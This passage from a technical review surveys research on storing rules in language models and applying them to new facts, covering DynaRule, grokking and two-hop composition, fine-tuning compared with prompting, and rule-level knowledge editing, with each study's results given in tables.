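A chain of reasoning needs different rules at different steps, so DynaRule selects them again as it goes:

1. After reading the question, the model scores all the stored rules and keeps the 100 that match best.
2. It writes the first reasoning step.
3. If it needs another rule, it outputs a special search token. The model's internal state at that token reflects its conclusions so far and becomes the new query.
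4. The 100 rules that best match the new query replace the old ones in the cache, and the model writes the next step.

For Charlie, the first search should find the rule about blue people. Once the model has written that Charlie is kind, the next search should find the rule about kind people.

The selection happens in the layer whose attention is most concentrated on a few rules, which is layer 23 in Qwen2.5-7B. During training, an extra loss penalises this layer for missing rules that the current step needs. Rules needed only at other steps count as wrong choices, so the model also learns when to use each rule.

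The language model's own weights stay frozen, except for the token embeddings, which must include the new search token. The trained matrices store a way of finding and reading rules. The rules remain a list of vectors outside the weights, so anyone can add a rule by encoding it or delete one by removing its vectors. DynaRule therefore needs no retraining for new rules, but its rules are not parametric in the sense used here.

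### RuleWorld

For DynaRule, Yu and colleagues built RuleWorld. Unlike in ProofWriter and FOLIO, all 3.37 million questions share one consistent collection of 4.94 million rules. A program generated the rules, and they are deliberately absurd, so a model can't know them from pretraining. One question asks how many muddy livers a medium duck has after a huge cat believes it. The answer takes four hops and five rules:

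1. If A believes B, B enters the royal court, so the duck is now there.
2. Anyone in the royal court is severely depressed.
3. Anyone severely depressed gets 2 eternal souls.
4. A medium duck has 10 muddy livers, and gaining 1 eternal soul brings 3 more, so the duck has 10 + 2 × 3 = 16.

Other questions need a single rule, or up to eight rules for several independent sub-questions. Answers are numbers, states or places.

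Yu and colleagues trained DynaRule on about 111,000 questions and 100,000 rules, then tested it on new questions about rules from the same pool. In each test, the model had access to between 100 and 10,000 rules. These are average accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B in per cent:

| Method | 100 rules | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules in the prompt | 45.2 | 30.3 | not tested |
| Best text search, results in the prompt | not tested | 28.6 | 19.4 |
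| KBLaM | 91.2 | 68.9 | 0.0 |
| SR-KI | 89.6 | 62.7 | 37.1 |
| DynaRule | 94.8 | 84.8 | 57.0 |

The earlier methods KBLaM and SR-KI also put knowledge into the cache but don't select it again at each step. They do nearly as well as DynaRule with 100 rules, but DynaRule leads by 19.9 points with 10,000.

DynaRule also finds the right rules much more often than SR-KI. When limited to the number of rules a step needs, it picks 90.5% of the correct ones from 10,000 rules in English, compared with 29.0% for SR-KI. For rules in logical notation, the figures are 86.1% and 24.2%.

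Long chains remain difficult. With 10,000 English rules, DynaRule correctly answered 80% of single-rule questions, 60% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 24% of four-hop questions. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so the rise from three to four hops means little. Eight of the eleven question types involve no chaining, so the average retrieval rate understates how hard chaining is. In a chain, retrieving one wrong rule makes the next search start from the wrong place. Yu and colleagues also note that compressing a rule into vectors loses information.

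Larger models with 1,000 rules in their prompts did worse than the 7-billion-parameter DynaRule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 77.6% and GPT-5.5 72.8%, compared with 89.4% for DynaRule when weighted the same way. But only DynaRule had trained on RuleWorld, which has unstated conventions. In the duck problem, one prompted model answered 10 because the duck "gets" eternal souls, while the next rule applies to someone who "gains" them. In RuleWorld, the two words are equivalent. The model must also apply the last rule twice for two souls, though the rule mentions only one. Yu and colleagues count this answer as a reasoning error, but it is a defensible reading of the text. Three other models, including GPT-5.1, scored between 74% and 90% when their prompts contained only the necessary rules, and conventions like these may account for some of their errors.

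### Unseen rules and missing rules

The main test reused rules from training, so the trained matrices could in principle have memorised them. Yu and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

In one test, the correct rules were removed from the cache and the others were left in. Accuracy fell sharply, often to zero, so the model had been relying on the rules in the cache rather than on copies in its weights.

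In the other, they used rules that had no overlap with the training rules. With 10,000 rules, accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 57.0% on the familiar ones. DynaRule had therefore learned a way of reading rules that mostly transfers to new ones. How far it transfers is less certain, because the training rules already included all 600 of RuleWorld's action and environment rules, which link the steps in long chains like the duck's. The unseen set must have either used newly generated rules of these kinds or left them out, and leaving them out would make the test easier.

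### No results on ProofWriter or FOLIO

None of these three systems has been tested on ProofWriter or FOLIO. Doc-to-LoRA was tested on reading comprehension and Internalizer on recitation. Yu and colleagues mention ProofWriter and FOLIO only to compare them with RuleWorld.

Answering "Unknown" could be especially hard for DynaRule, because it requires ruling out every possible proof and the model can use only the 100 best-matching rules at a time. A ProofWriter theory has few enough rules to fit in the cache at once, but a large rulebook doesn't.

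Doc-to-LoRA could in principle store a fixed rulebook in one adapter and apply it to new facts. The prompt would then contain only the question and the facts about a new person. Charakorn and colleagues did not try this. Their training questions are about the stored document and add no new facts, so the hypernetwork was trained little on producing adapters for such a task.

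## Transformers trained on one set of rules and tested on new facts

The most direct way to test whether a model has stored rules in its weights is to train it on examples that follow a fixed set of rules, then test it on new facts. ProofWriter can't be used for this test because every prompt includes the rules. Several research groups have run it on other data, mostly by training small transformers from scratch so that they know exactly what the model has seen. Their models learn the rules from solved examples rather than from sentences that state them.

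The studies differ in what they count as a new fact and in whether the model learns that fact in training or reads it in the prompt, and the results depend heavily on both.

### Two-hop questions and grokking

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, began with a single rule, composition. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. In general, for entities h, b and t and relations r₁ and r₂:

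(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⇒ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

The entity b, here Michelle, is the bridge. The prompt contains only h, r₁ and r₂, and the model has to output t immediately, without writing down the bridge. It therefore needs the rule and both facts in its weights.

Wang and colleagues generated a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 relations per entity, which gives 40,000 facts. The training data included all of them, but only 38,000 also appeared in two-hop examples, which combine two facts. One test used new pairs of those 38,000 facts, and a harder one used pairs of the other 2,000.

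The model was an eight-layer transformer like GPT-2, and its training data had 7.2 two-hop examples for every combined fact. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered over 99% of the training questions correctly but at most 9.2% of the questions about new pairs of combined facts. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers use the term grokking for generalisation that appears long after training accuracy is almost perfect, and first reported it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks.

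Accuracy on pairs of isolated facts stayed at zero even after 2 million training steps, although the model had learned all 2,000 facts and could apply the rule to thousands of other pairs it had never seen.

The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to facts, while the total amount of data made little difference. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new pairs before its training accuracy had levelled off. One possible explanation is that looking up facts takes less storage than memorising answers. At a ratio of 7.2, a model that memorises every answer has to store 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers. A model that looks up two facts in turn needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training usually includes weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster,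 as this explanation predicts.

Real datasets rarely have such a high ratio of inferred facts to the facts they are inferred from. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) raised the ratio by adding synthetic inferred facts to real ones, and reached up to 95–100% accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even false additions could help, which they attribute to the model having to rely on how relations connect instead of memorising answers.

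### Why comparison works and composition doesn't

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and causal tracing to find out how the model answers. The logit lens shows which entity a middle layer's activations represent by converting them into a prediction, as if that layer were the last one. In causal tracing, they replaced one activation with the corresponding one from another question and checked whether the answer changed.

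After grokking, the model's lower layers, up to layer 5, looked up the first fact and stored the bridge. Its upper layers, 5 to 8, used the bridge and r₂ to look up the second fact. Wang and colleagues call this pathway the generalising circuit.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't retrieve a fact stored only in the lower layers. The second lookup needs its own copy of the fact, and training creates one only if the fact appears as the second hop of some example, which isolated facts never do. The activations support this explanation: for questions about isolated facts, the model found the correct bridge and failed only afterwards.

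In a second task, the model compared two entities, for example by judging whether one was younger than, older than or the same age as the other. The data covered 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and 10% of the facts were isolated. The model again needed grokking, but this time it also succeeded on isolated facts. It retrieved both values in parallel in its lower layers and used its upper layers only to compare them, so it needed to store each fact only once.

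ProofWriter's proofs are more like composition. To conclude that Charlie is young, a model has to get from "blue" to "kind" before it can use "Kind people are young". If a model stored that rule the way Wang's models stored facts, it would need a copy of the rule in the layers that handle the second step. This is an extrapolation, because Wang's models stored facts about particular entities, not if-then rules. It applies only when a model answers without writing out its reasoning. Once the model has written "Charlie is kind", that sentence is part of its input, so the model can look up the next rule from its first layer onwards.

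Wang and colleagues also built a harder comparison task, in which the model had to connect two entities through others, using about 28,000 facts per attribute. A grokked transformer scored 99.3% with the facts and the rule stored in its weights. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given all the facts or a relevant selection in their prompts, scored between 11% and 37%, while guessing would score 33%. Those two models date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. The grokked transformer's score does show that storing facts and a rule in the weights can work very well when the inference suits the architecture.

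### Getting a fact into the second hop

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the first and second hops separately. With long enough training, a transformer could use an isolated fact in the first hop if the second fact was a combined one. It never learned to use an isolated fact in the second hop when the first fact was a combined one. They then removed every training example that used certain combined facts in the second hop. The model failed on exactly those facts in the second hop, although it still used them correctly in the first.

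One fix is to share weights between layers, so that both lookups read from the same stored facts. When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers reuse the weights of the lower four, the model slowly learned to combine isolated facts. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ran a block of four layers several times in a row. With one pass, the model failed to combine isolated facts. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds through the data, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, never learned to combine them. More passes at test time also let the looped models follow longer chains than those in training, though too many passes made the answers worse.

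Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the ordinary architecture and changed the training data. They showed the model each fact a second time with a meaningless filler token in front, which moves the entity to the position where the bridge entity appears in a two-hop question. On a small set of 4,000 facts about 200 entities, the model reached full accuracy on pairs of isolated facts, although no training example had combined them.

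Removing parts of this method shows what it depends on:

- When only the isolated facts had the filler format, the model could not combine them. The combined facts needed it too, apparently because they link the new format to the two-hop examples.
- When only some of the isolated facts had the format, the model succeeded on only some of the questions.
- Without any two-hop examples, it failed on all pairs, so the format alone didn't teach the rule.

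On the full network of 2,000 entities, accuracy on isolated facts rose but did not reach 100% by the end of training. Still, the result shows that ordinary transformers aren't inherently limited to zero accuracy on these facts.

### Two thousand facts added later

In all these experiments, the isolated facts were in the training data from the start, but in practice new facts usually arrive after a model has learned the rules. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this case with a transformer whose layers share weights, a design that can learn to combine isolated facts.

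They first trained the model on a network like Wang's, again with 38,000 combined and 2,000 isolated facts. It fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps it began to find the bridge for pairs of isolated facts. Its final answers became reliable only after a million steps, when it had learned the rule by the usual standard.

Next they created 2,000 new facts. Each entity had used only 20 of the 200 relations, so they picked unused relations for existing entities and assigned each a target. No entity or relation was new, only the links between them. They then fine-tuned the model on three kinds of data:

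1. the 2,000 new facts, each on its own
2. 8,000 of the old combined facts, to limit forgetting
3. every two-hop question that those 8,000 old facts could answer

The new facts therefore went into the weights, and no training question combined them with anything. He and colleagues report accuracy as learning curves over 40,000 steps, without exact percentages. The curves show that when the new fact came first, the model could often find the bridge and complete the second hop as soon as it had learned the fact. When the new fact came second, the model still found the bridge but couldn't give the answer.

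If the model has already learned where Susan was born and then learns that Barack's doctor is Susan, it can answer where Barack's doctor was born. But if it has already learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and then learns the name of Michelle's doctor, it can't name the doctor of Barack's wife.

Missing copies in the upper layers can't fully explain this failure, because the layers share their weights. Training time may be part of the explanation, since the original isolated facts needed about a million steps and the fine-tuning lasted 40,000. He and colleagues conclude that new facts need either another period of grokking or many more training examples that combine them. Either way, the model can't simply apply its rule to new facts it learns.

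They also compared models that had learned the original facts in different ways. One was trained on extra questions that paired each isolated fact with a combined fact, in both positions. It learned the same two-stage method in about 300,000 steps, without the long delay of grokking, and handled the new facts equally well. Grokking therefore gave no advantage when there were enough worked examples.

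Another model was trained with extra questions only for the second position. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, and it answered questions about the original isolated facts as well as the others did. But the logit lens showed no bridge in its middle layers, and after fine-tuning it memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. High accuracy on unseen questions had not revealed this, just as high accuracy on one kind of SimpleLogic problem had not shown that BERT was using forward chaining.

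### People who never appeared in a two-hop text

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used English instead of symbols and tested models on people they had never seen in a two-hop text, rather than on new links. They invented 100,000 people, each with a short biography, a friend and an enemy, and trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch. The training text included biographies for everyone, but two-hop statements, such as when someone's friend was born, for only one of two groups. Each person's friend and enemy belonged to the same group as that person.

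After fine-tuning on two-hop questions about part of the first group, the best GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the rest of that group. It correctly answered only 1% of two-hop questions about the second group, although it got 82% of the single-fact questions about that group right. A Llama-style model had a larger gap on the second group, scoring 99% on single-fact questions and 1% on two-hop questions. None of the nine training formats raised the two-hop score for the second group above 2%.

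For the first group, accuracy stayed at 2% when the training statements named the bridge ("X's friend Y was born in …") and rose to 54% when they omitted the name. Only the version without the name trains the model to find the bridge itself.

Some of the 76% may come from remembered answers rather than reasoning, because the two-hop statements in the training text covered the people in the test. Three-hop accuracy was 1% to 2% for both groups, which is consistent with this. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method of combining facts.

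### Rules as changes of state

So far the new facts have always been in the weights. Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, put only the rules there and supplied the facts in the prompt, which is sense (c) from the first section. They describe a task as a finite-state machine. A state s lists what is currently true, an action a may change it, and a transition function F contains all the rules:

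F(s, a) = s′, the new state, if s meets every condition for a

F(s, a) = ⊥, meaning "not allowed", otherwise

In Blocksworld, a classic planning exercise, a state records where each block is and whether the gripper holds one. One rule is that the gripper can pick up a block only if the gripper is empty and nothing is on top of the block. This rule applies to any blocks in any arrangement.

Long and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on records of actions and their results. They then gave the model situations that were not in the training data, without any of those records in the prompt, and asked which actions were allowed or what would happen next. They used three settings:

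- **Synthetic worlds.** Actions have fixed names and, in the next-state test, no description of what they do, so the model can know their effects only from training.
- **Planning.** There are 13 standard domains, including Blocksworld. The model may have read about some of them in pretraining.
- **Code execution.** The model predicts a program's next operation or its output, for programs from repositories that were not in the training data. The prompt contains the program, and the model had already seen code in pretraining, so this setting is the weakest test of newly stored rules.

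Accuracy fell as the training data covered more types of action, although the rules for the existing actions stayed the same. The figures are in per cent:

| Task | 5 action types | 20 action types |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an allowed action (synthetic) | 88.1 | 65.1 |
| Predict the next state (synthetic) | 98.7 | 47.7 |
| Choose the next operation (code) | 92.6 | 79.0 |

Learning 15 more actions halved the model's accuracy on the next-state test, even though the test used the same 200 questions about the same five actions each time and their rules had not changed. Because the total amount of training was fixed, the model was probably trained less on each type of action when there were 20, which may account for part of the drop. Three larger models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, lost less accuracy at choosing allowed actions.

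Broader coverage had the opposite effect. Here Long and colleagues kept the rules and the number of training steps fixed but drew the examples from more starting situations or programs. In the synthetic worlds, they increased the number from 50 to 1,600:

| Task | Fewest sources | Most sources |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an allowed action (synthetic) | 39.0 | 61.8 |
| Predict the next state (synthetic) | 20.8 | 46.3 |
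| Predict a program's output | 19.2 | 28.6 |
| The same, with the order of executed lines in the prompt | 18.0 | 37.0 |

Accuracy also rose in 12 of the 13 planning domains, by 18 points in Blocksworld. Training on a rule applied in many situations helped more than repeating the same few situations, presumably because repetition lets a model memorise them.

The length of the training sequences mattered even more. In one synthetic test, the model read a starting state and a series of actions and had to give the final state. A model trained only on series of 16 actions averaged 64.4% over the tested lengths, while a model trained on a mixture of 1, 4, 8 and 16 actions averaged 99.0%, although both had processed the same number of examples. On single actions, the model trained only on 16 was 59 points behind. If it had stored the rule for each action, one action should have been easier than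 sixteen. The 99.0% average comes from one training run, but it is the strongest evidence in these studies that a model can apply rules from its weights to new facts in its prompt.

The planning results vary far more. When the model had to list every allowed action without a mistake, Qwen3-8B scored 97.2% in VisitAll and 86.0% in Blocksworld, but 18.0% in Logistics and 4.2% in FloorTile. A good score on one set of stored rules therefore doesn't predict how well the same model will do on another.

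### New in the weights or new in the prompt

The phrase "new facts" covers quite different tests in these studies:

| Study | What was new | Where the facts were | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, composition | Combinations of facts learned separately | Weights | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, comparison | Combinations of facts learned separately | Weights | Success after grokking |
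| Venuto and Venuto | Combinations of facts learned separately | Weights, with each fact in two formats | Full accuracy on a small network |
| He and colleagues | New links between known entities | Weights, by later fine-tuning | Success in the first hop only |
| Karmim and colleagues | Combinations of facts about people absent from two-hop texts | Weights | 1–2% |
| Long and colleagues | New states | Prompt | Up to 99.0% in synthetic worlds |

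Most of the failures occur when the model has to retrieve a fact from its weights after an earlier retrieval, without writing anything in between. Long's models avoid this problem because the facts are in their input and only the rules have to come from their weights. The GPT-2 model that was given CLUTRR's family facts in its prompt had the same advantage and also did well.

This comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because Long's models had ordinary pretraining, those in the composition studies were trained from scratch, and the tasks have little in common. A cleaner experiment would be to teach one model a fixed set of rules, then give it the same new facts once in the prompt and once by fine-tuning. If accuracy fell only when the facts were given by fine-tuning, the stored rules would be sound and the model's difficulty would be in retrieving the facts.

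## Fine-tuning on statements compared with reading them in the prompt

The models in the composition studies learned a rule from thousands of solved examples. A new tax rule usually comes as a sentence instead, so it matters whether a pretrained model can learn a statement by fine-tuning and then work out what follows from it. The obvious comparison is with the same model reading the statement in its prompt.

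### Femp, glon and troff

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They wrote statements about things with made-up names, so the model couldn't know the answers from pretraining. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the statements, gave another copy all of them in its prompt, and tested both on the same questions. They counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

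The first test, on reversals, used 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening words. The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp", which follows from the training statement, and "glon are more dangerous than femp", which contradicts it.

The second test used 69 syllogisms. One training example states that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. The question names only yomp and troff, and the model has to pick the right statement, "All troff are yomp", from six options. The model had at least seen the two premises together in training.

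Before training, the model Lampinen and colleagues tested scored close to chance on both reversals (where chance is 50%) and syllogisms (about 17%). Fine-tuning raised the syllogism score above chance, but the model did much better with the statements in its prompt. On reversals, the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin.

Fine-tuned models may have scored above chance on syllogisms through word association. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because it associates the words. That conclusion is valid, but if "some" replaces "all", the same association leads to an invalid one.

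The largest gap appeared on an older dataset about fictional celebrities, from the 2023 study that named this failure the reversal curse. Given a description of a person, the model had to pick the right name from four options. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, far worse than guessing. In training, some names had always come before their descriptions, while others had also come after them. When the question gave a description first, the fine-tuned model always chose a name from the second group.

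Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the model much less accurate when the text was in its prompt. The other tests used made-up words, so they may understate the advantage of prompting over fine-tuning.

The third dataset is more like a rulebook. It describes 110 connected categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, again with nonsense words. With real words in their place, the articles might state that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, and the model has to infer that dogs are warm-blooded. Prompting again did better than fine-tuning overall, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning by itself did better than chance on reversals here, perhaps because other facts gave clues to the answer. For example, learning that eagles have wings can help a model connect eagles with birds.

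The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles stated only the larger category they belong to, so the model had to infer everything else. This is close to applying known rules to a new individual. Having the text in the prompt barely helped, so the difficulty of these questions can't lie only in storing the statements in the weights.

Fine-tuning sometimes works better than prompting. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did better on some tests, including the syllogisms, after fine-tuning on the text than with the text in its prompt. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) compared the two methods in models with 125 million to 30 billion weights and found that fine-tuned models can generalise well to unfamiliar data. But those models learned how to do a task from a few examples, rather than learning a statement and deducing its consequences.

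McClelland, a psychologist and one of Lampinen's co-authors, also worked on a study comparing models with people. People generalised robustly from new material, while fine-tuned models largely failed to. Models given the material in their prompts did as well as people who had not found an efficient way to represent it.

### Training on the consequences

If a model reasons better from statements in its prompt than from statements it was fine-tuned on, it can use the prompt to prepare its own training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse single sentences. They also gave it the whole dataset and had it write down what followed from combining one document with the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on the original text and these inferences.

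This greatly improved the fine-tuned models, which often did better than the model with the original text in its prompt. Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences also helped, possibly because a model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text makes predictable.

The improved scores are weaker evidence of reasoning from memory. If the training data includes "glon are less dangerous than femp", the model can answer the reversal question by recalling that sentence. With this method, much of the reasoning therefore happens when the data is prepared rather than when the question is asked. That works when someone can list the consequences in advance. But a tax rule applies to taxpayers who aren't yet known, so nobody can write out all their tax bills beforehand.

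### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A model can learn statements through fine-tuning and still fail to combine them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models could answer at most 6% of questions about these facts. After training, they recalled at least 97% of the facts but still failed most questions that combined two of them.

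For example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. Dai and colleagues use the term "knowing–using gap" for the difference between recalling facts and using them. Full fine-tuning memorised facts faster than LoRA but didn't close the gap.

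They looked for the cause with a method they call self-patching:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the two-hop question and save the vectors that one layer computes for the word "embryo".
2. Run the model on the same question again, but replace the vectors for "embryo" at a different layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether the answer is now correct.

They tried every pair of layers. The method adds no information from outside the model, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the fact in some form but not in a layer where the rest of the computation could use it. These are the results on the biomedical facts, in per cent:

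| Model | Recall of single facts | Two-hop, direct answer | Two-hop, written reasoning | Two-hop, vectors from an unrelated fact | Two-hop, self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

The last column is an upper bound because the researchers used the correct answers to find the most effective layers. Even vectors from an unrelated fact helped a little, so part of the gain comes from disturbing the model rather than moving the right information. Writing out the reasoning steps helped larger models more, and brought the 7-billion-parameter model within about 11 points of self-patching.

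Questions about what two things have in common were much easier, with accuracy of 77% to 98% without patching. For example, a model that had learned separately which protein carries each of two drugs might have to name the protein that carries both. The answer to either training question is also the answer to the test question, so the model doesn't really need to combine the two facts.

The useful vectors came from early and late layers and worked when moved to the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores a fact in layers that support recall but not in those where the model does multi-step reasoning. Moving a late vector to a middle layer also lets the model process it a second time, much as looped transformers do. But that can't explain why the early vectors work, because moving them forward skips layers.

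With further training, the stored information sometimes spread to layers where the model could use it unaided, but in other cases it stopped before reaching them. Once a model can recite a fact, its loss on that fact is close to zero and the gradients become too small to change the weights much.

The researchers therefore added a second term to the loss, which keeps pushing after the model has memorised the fact:

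L = L_answer + λ · mean(‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²)

Here h_mid and h_late are the vectors for the entity in the question, halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, and the mean is over the entity's tokens. Training treats h_late as fixed and pulls h_mid towards it. With λ = 1, this nearly doubled two-hop accuracy in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% in relative terms in two Llama models, without hurting recall. If the Qwen models started near the 8% and 11% in the table, they would still get about four in five questions wrong after doubling.

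### Rote learning followed by one round of questions

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that a model can make much better use of memorised facts after a little more training. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as mother and child. In the first phase, Qwen2.5-1.5B memorised each pair with a meaningless token between the names, as in "Gene Finley X Cody Ross". In the second phase, it trained on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

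After 20 rounds of memorising, the model answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly. One round of training on 50 pairs per relation, all with the same question wording, raised accuracy to 76% on new wordings. The model had learned what the token meant and could apply that to pairs it had seen only while memorising. This also worked in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For facts about authors, eight rounds of training on a single pair with a single question raised accuracy to about 75%.

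More memorising made the second phase more effective. On the author facts, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three rounds of memorising, 89% after six and 98% after 20. So repeating a fact until the model has memorised it doesn't necessarily prevent the model from using it flexibly later.

This success mostly involves retrieving one fact under different wordings, which is easier than combining two. After training on the reversed form of some "mother" facts, the model correctly answered 26% of reversal questions about the others. It scored 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% with the facts in its prompt.

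For two-hop questions, the model first memorised who was whose mother, then learned where the children had studied. After 20 rounds of memorising the first relation, it scored 36% on questions that combined these facts, compared with 95% when the facts were in its prompt. Models with 0, 5, 10 or 15 rounds all scored 14%. On a multiple-choice version, accuracy was 8% without memorising and between 13% and 16% with it, and going from 15 to 20 rounds made no difference. The claim that deeper memorising improves reasoning therefore rests only on the 36% score after 20 rounds.

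The second phase can also attach a false meaning to true facts. After the model memorised 100 mother-and-child pairs, Wu and colleagues trained it on statements, for 50 of the pairs, that the mother was abusing the child. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs while still answering the original questions correctly. Checking the original facts would therefore not have revealed that the model had in effect learned a harmful general rule from examples.

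### Whales, mammals and belly buttons

Experiments on combining knowledge from pretraining with statements in the prompt began soon after RuleTaker. *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) gave RoBERTa the rule "A mammal has a belly button" in the prompt and asked whether a whale has a belly button. The model had to recall from pretraining that whales are mammals.

RoBERTa's training set had about 31,000 examples of this kind, with the category statement, such as "A whale is a mammal", removed from half of them. When every training example included that statement, the model answered False whenever it was missing, as if under a closed-world assumption. The test used different subjects and properties from the training data. RoBERTa scored 65.2% with only the question, 88.8% with the stated rule and distractors, and 99.7% when the prompt also contained the category statements.

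Most errors came from faulty memory. Talmor and colleagues asked the model separately about each category it needed. It scored 99.7% on the main questions when all these answers were correct and 13.0% when all were wrong. Adding corrections for the wrong answers to the prompt raised the overall score from 88.8% to 98.3%. The model could therefore combine a remembered rule with a stated one very reliably if it recalled the first correctly. It had learned the remembered rules in pretraining, where a fact such as whales being mammals appears in many contexts, whereas Dai's models learned each new fact from a fixed question.

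Training a model to reason can also damage what it remembers. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?*, trained BERT to fill in missing words in conclusions, using examples from Leap-of-Thought and from Wikidata. They then tested it on related sentences that the training should not have affected:

| Training data | Knowledge kept with BERT's usual training method (%) | Knowledge kept when trained only to fill in answers (%) |
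|---|---|---|
| Leap-of-Thought | 23.3 | 6.3 |
| Wikidata | 65.7 | 41.3 |

BERT forgot most of the tested knowledge in three of the four cases, even though it scored at least 98% on the reasoning tasks. Its reasoning was also fragile. After the usual training on Leap-of-Thought, replacing words in the premises with synonyms lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 64.4%.

Some of the forgotten knowledge may still have been in the weights. BERT had learned to look for answers in the premises, and the memory test had no premises. Wu's results show that facts can be hard to retrieve with one wording and become available after brief training. Yuan and colleagues suggest putting the reasoning skill in a separate adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. They tested only BERT and similar models, so the size of the loss can't be assumed to apply to current models.

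### Changing a rule the model already knows

When a law changes, a model has to replace an old rule rather than learn an entirely new one. Knowledge editing aims to make such changes without retraining the whole model, but most methods are designed for single facts. Even changing one fact can require changes to related facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) mined 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata, such as pairs of inverse relations, to identify these related facts. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) notes that formalising the rules needed to test for these further changes takes a lot of work.

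A rule has far more consequences than a fact, and those consequences take different forms. Suppose someone edits a model to change the geometric mean of a and b from √(a × b) to √(a + b). The model should now give the new formula, describe it as the square root of the sum, and calculate 5 instead of 12 for the numbers 16 and 9. An edit might change the formula the model gives but leave it calculating 12.

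Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *RuleEdit*, built a benchmark of rules and their instances from law, medicine and history. One rule sets the penalty for drivers with a breath alcohol concentration between 0.20% and 0.80%, and one of its instances is a question about a driver with 0.56%. The mixed set, RULEmix, has 9,450 rules and 90,675 instances.

The paper's own method, RTE, uses a separate network to turn each new rule into vectors. For each question, a second network combines the vectors of the relevant rules and adds them to the keys and values in every attention layer. Like DynaRule, RTE leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so the rules are not stored in them.

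The other methods in the comparison work differently. ROME calculates a small change to selected weights, MEND uses a trained network to produce the change, and GRACE stores edits in a lookup table. These are the word-overlap scores for LLaMA-2-7B after edits for all the test rules, in per cent:

| Method | The rule as taught | The rule reworded | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
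| MEND | 10.1 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| LoRA | 10.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| GRACE | 85.8 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| RTE | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.3 |

GRACE reproduced the rules well in their original wording but almost never applied them. RTE did best on instances, although its networks had trained on other rules together with their instances. Its instance score fell from 68.7% after three edits to 39.3% after all of them. ROME scored 95.3% on instances after three edits, but repeated changes to the same weights ruined the model.

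In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put 200 altered rules from mathematics and physics, including the rule for the geometric mean, directly into the weights. To find where a model stores each form of a rule, they added noise to the rule's name in the input, then restored one layer at a time and measured how far the correct answer recovered. In GPT-J-6B, formulas and descriptions depended most on layers 2 to 4, while worked instances depended on layers 13 to 15. Three other models showed a similar split.

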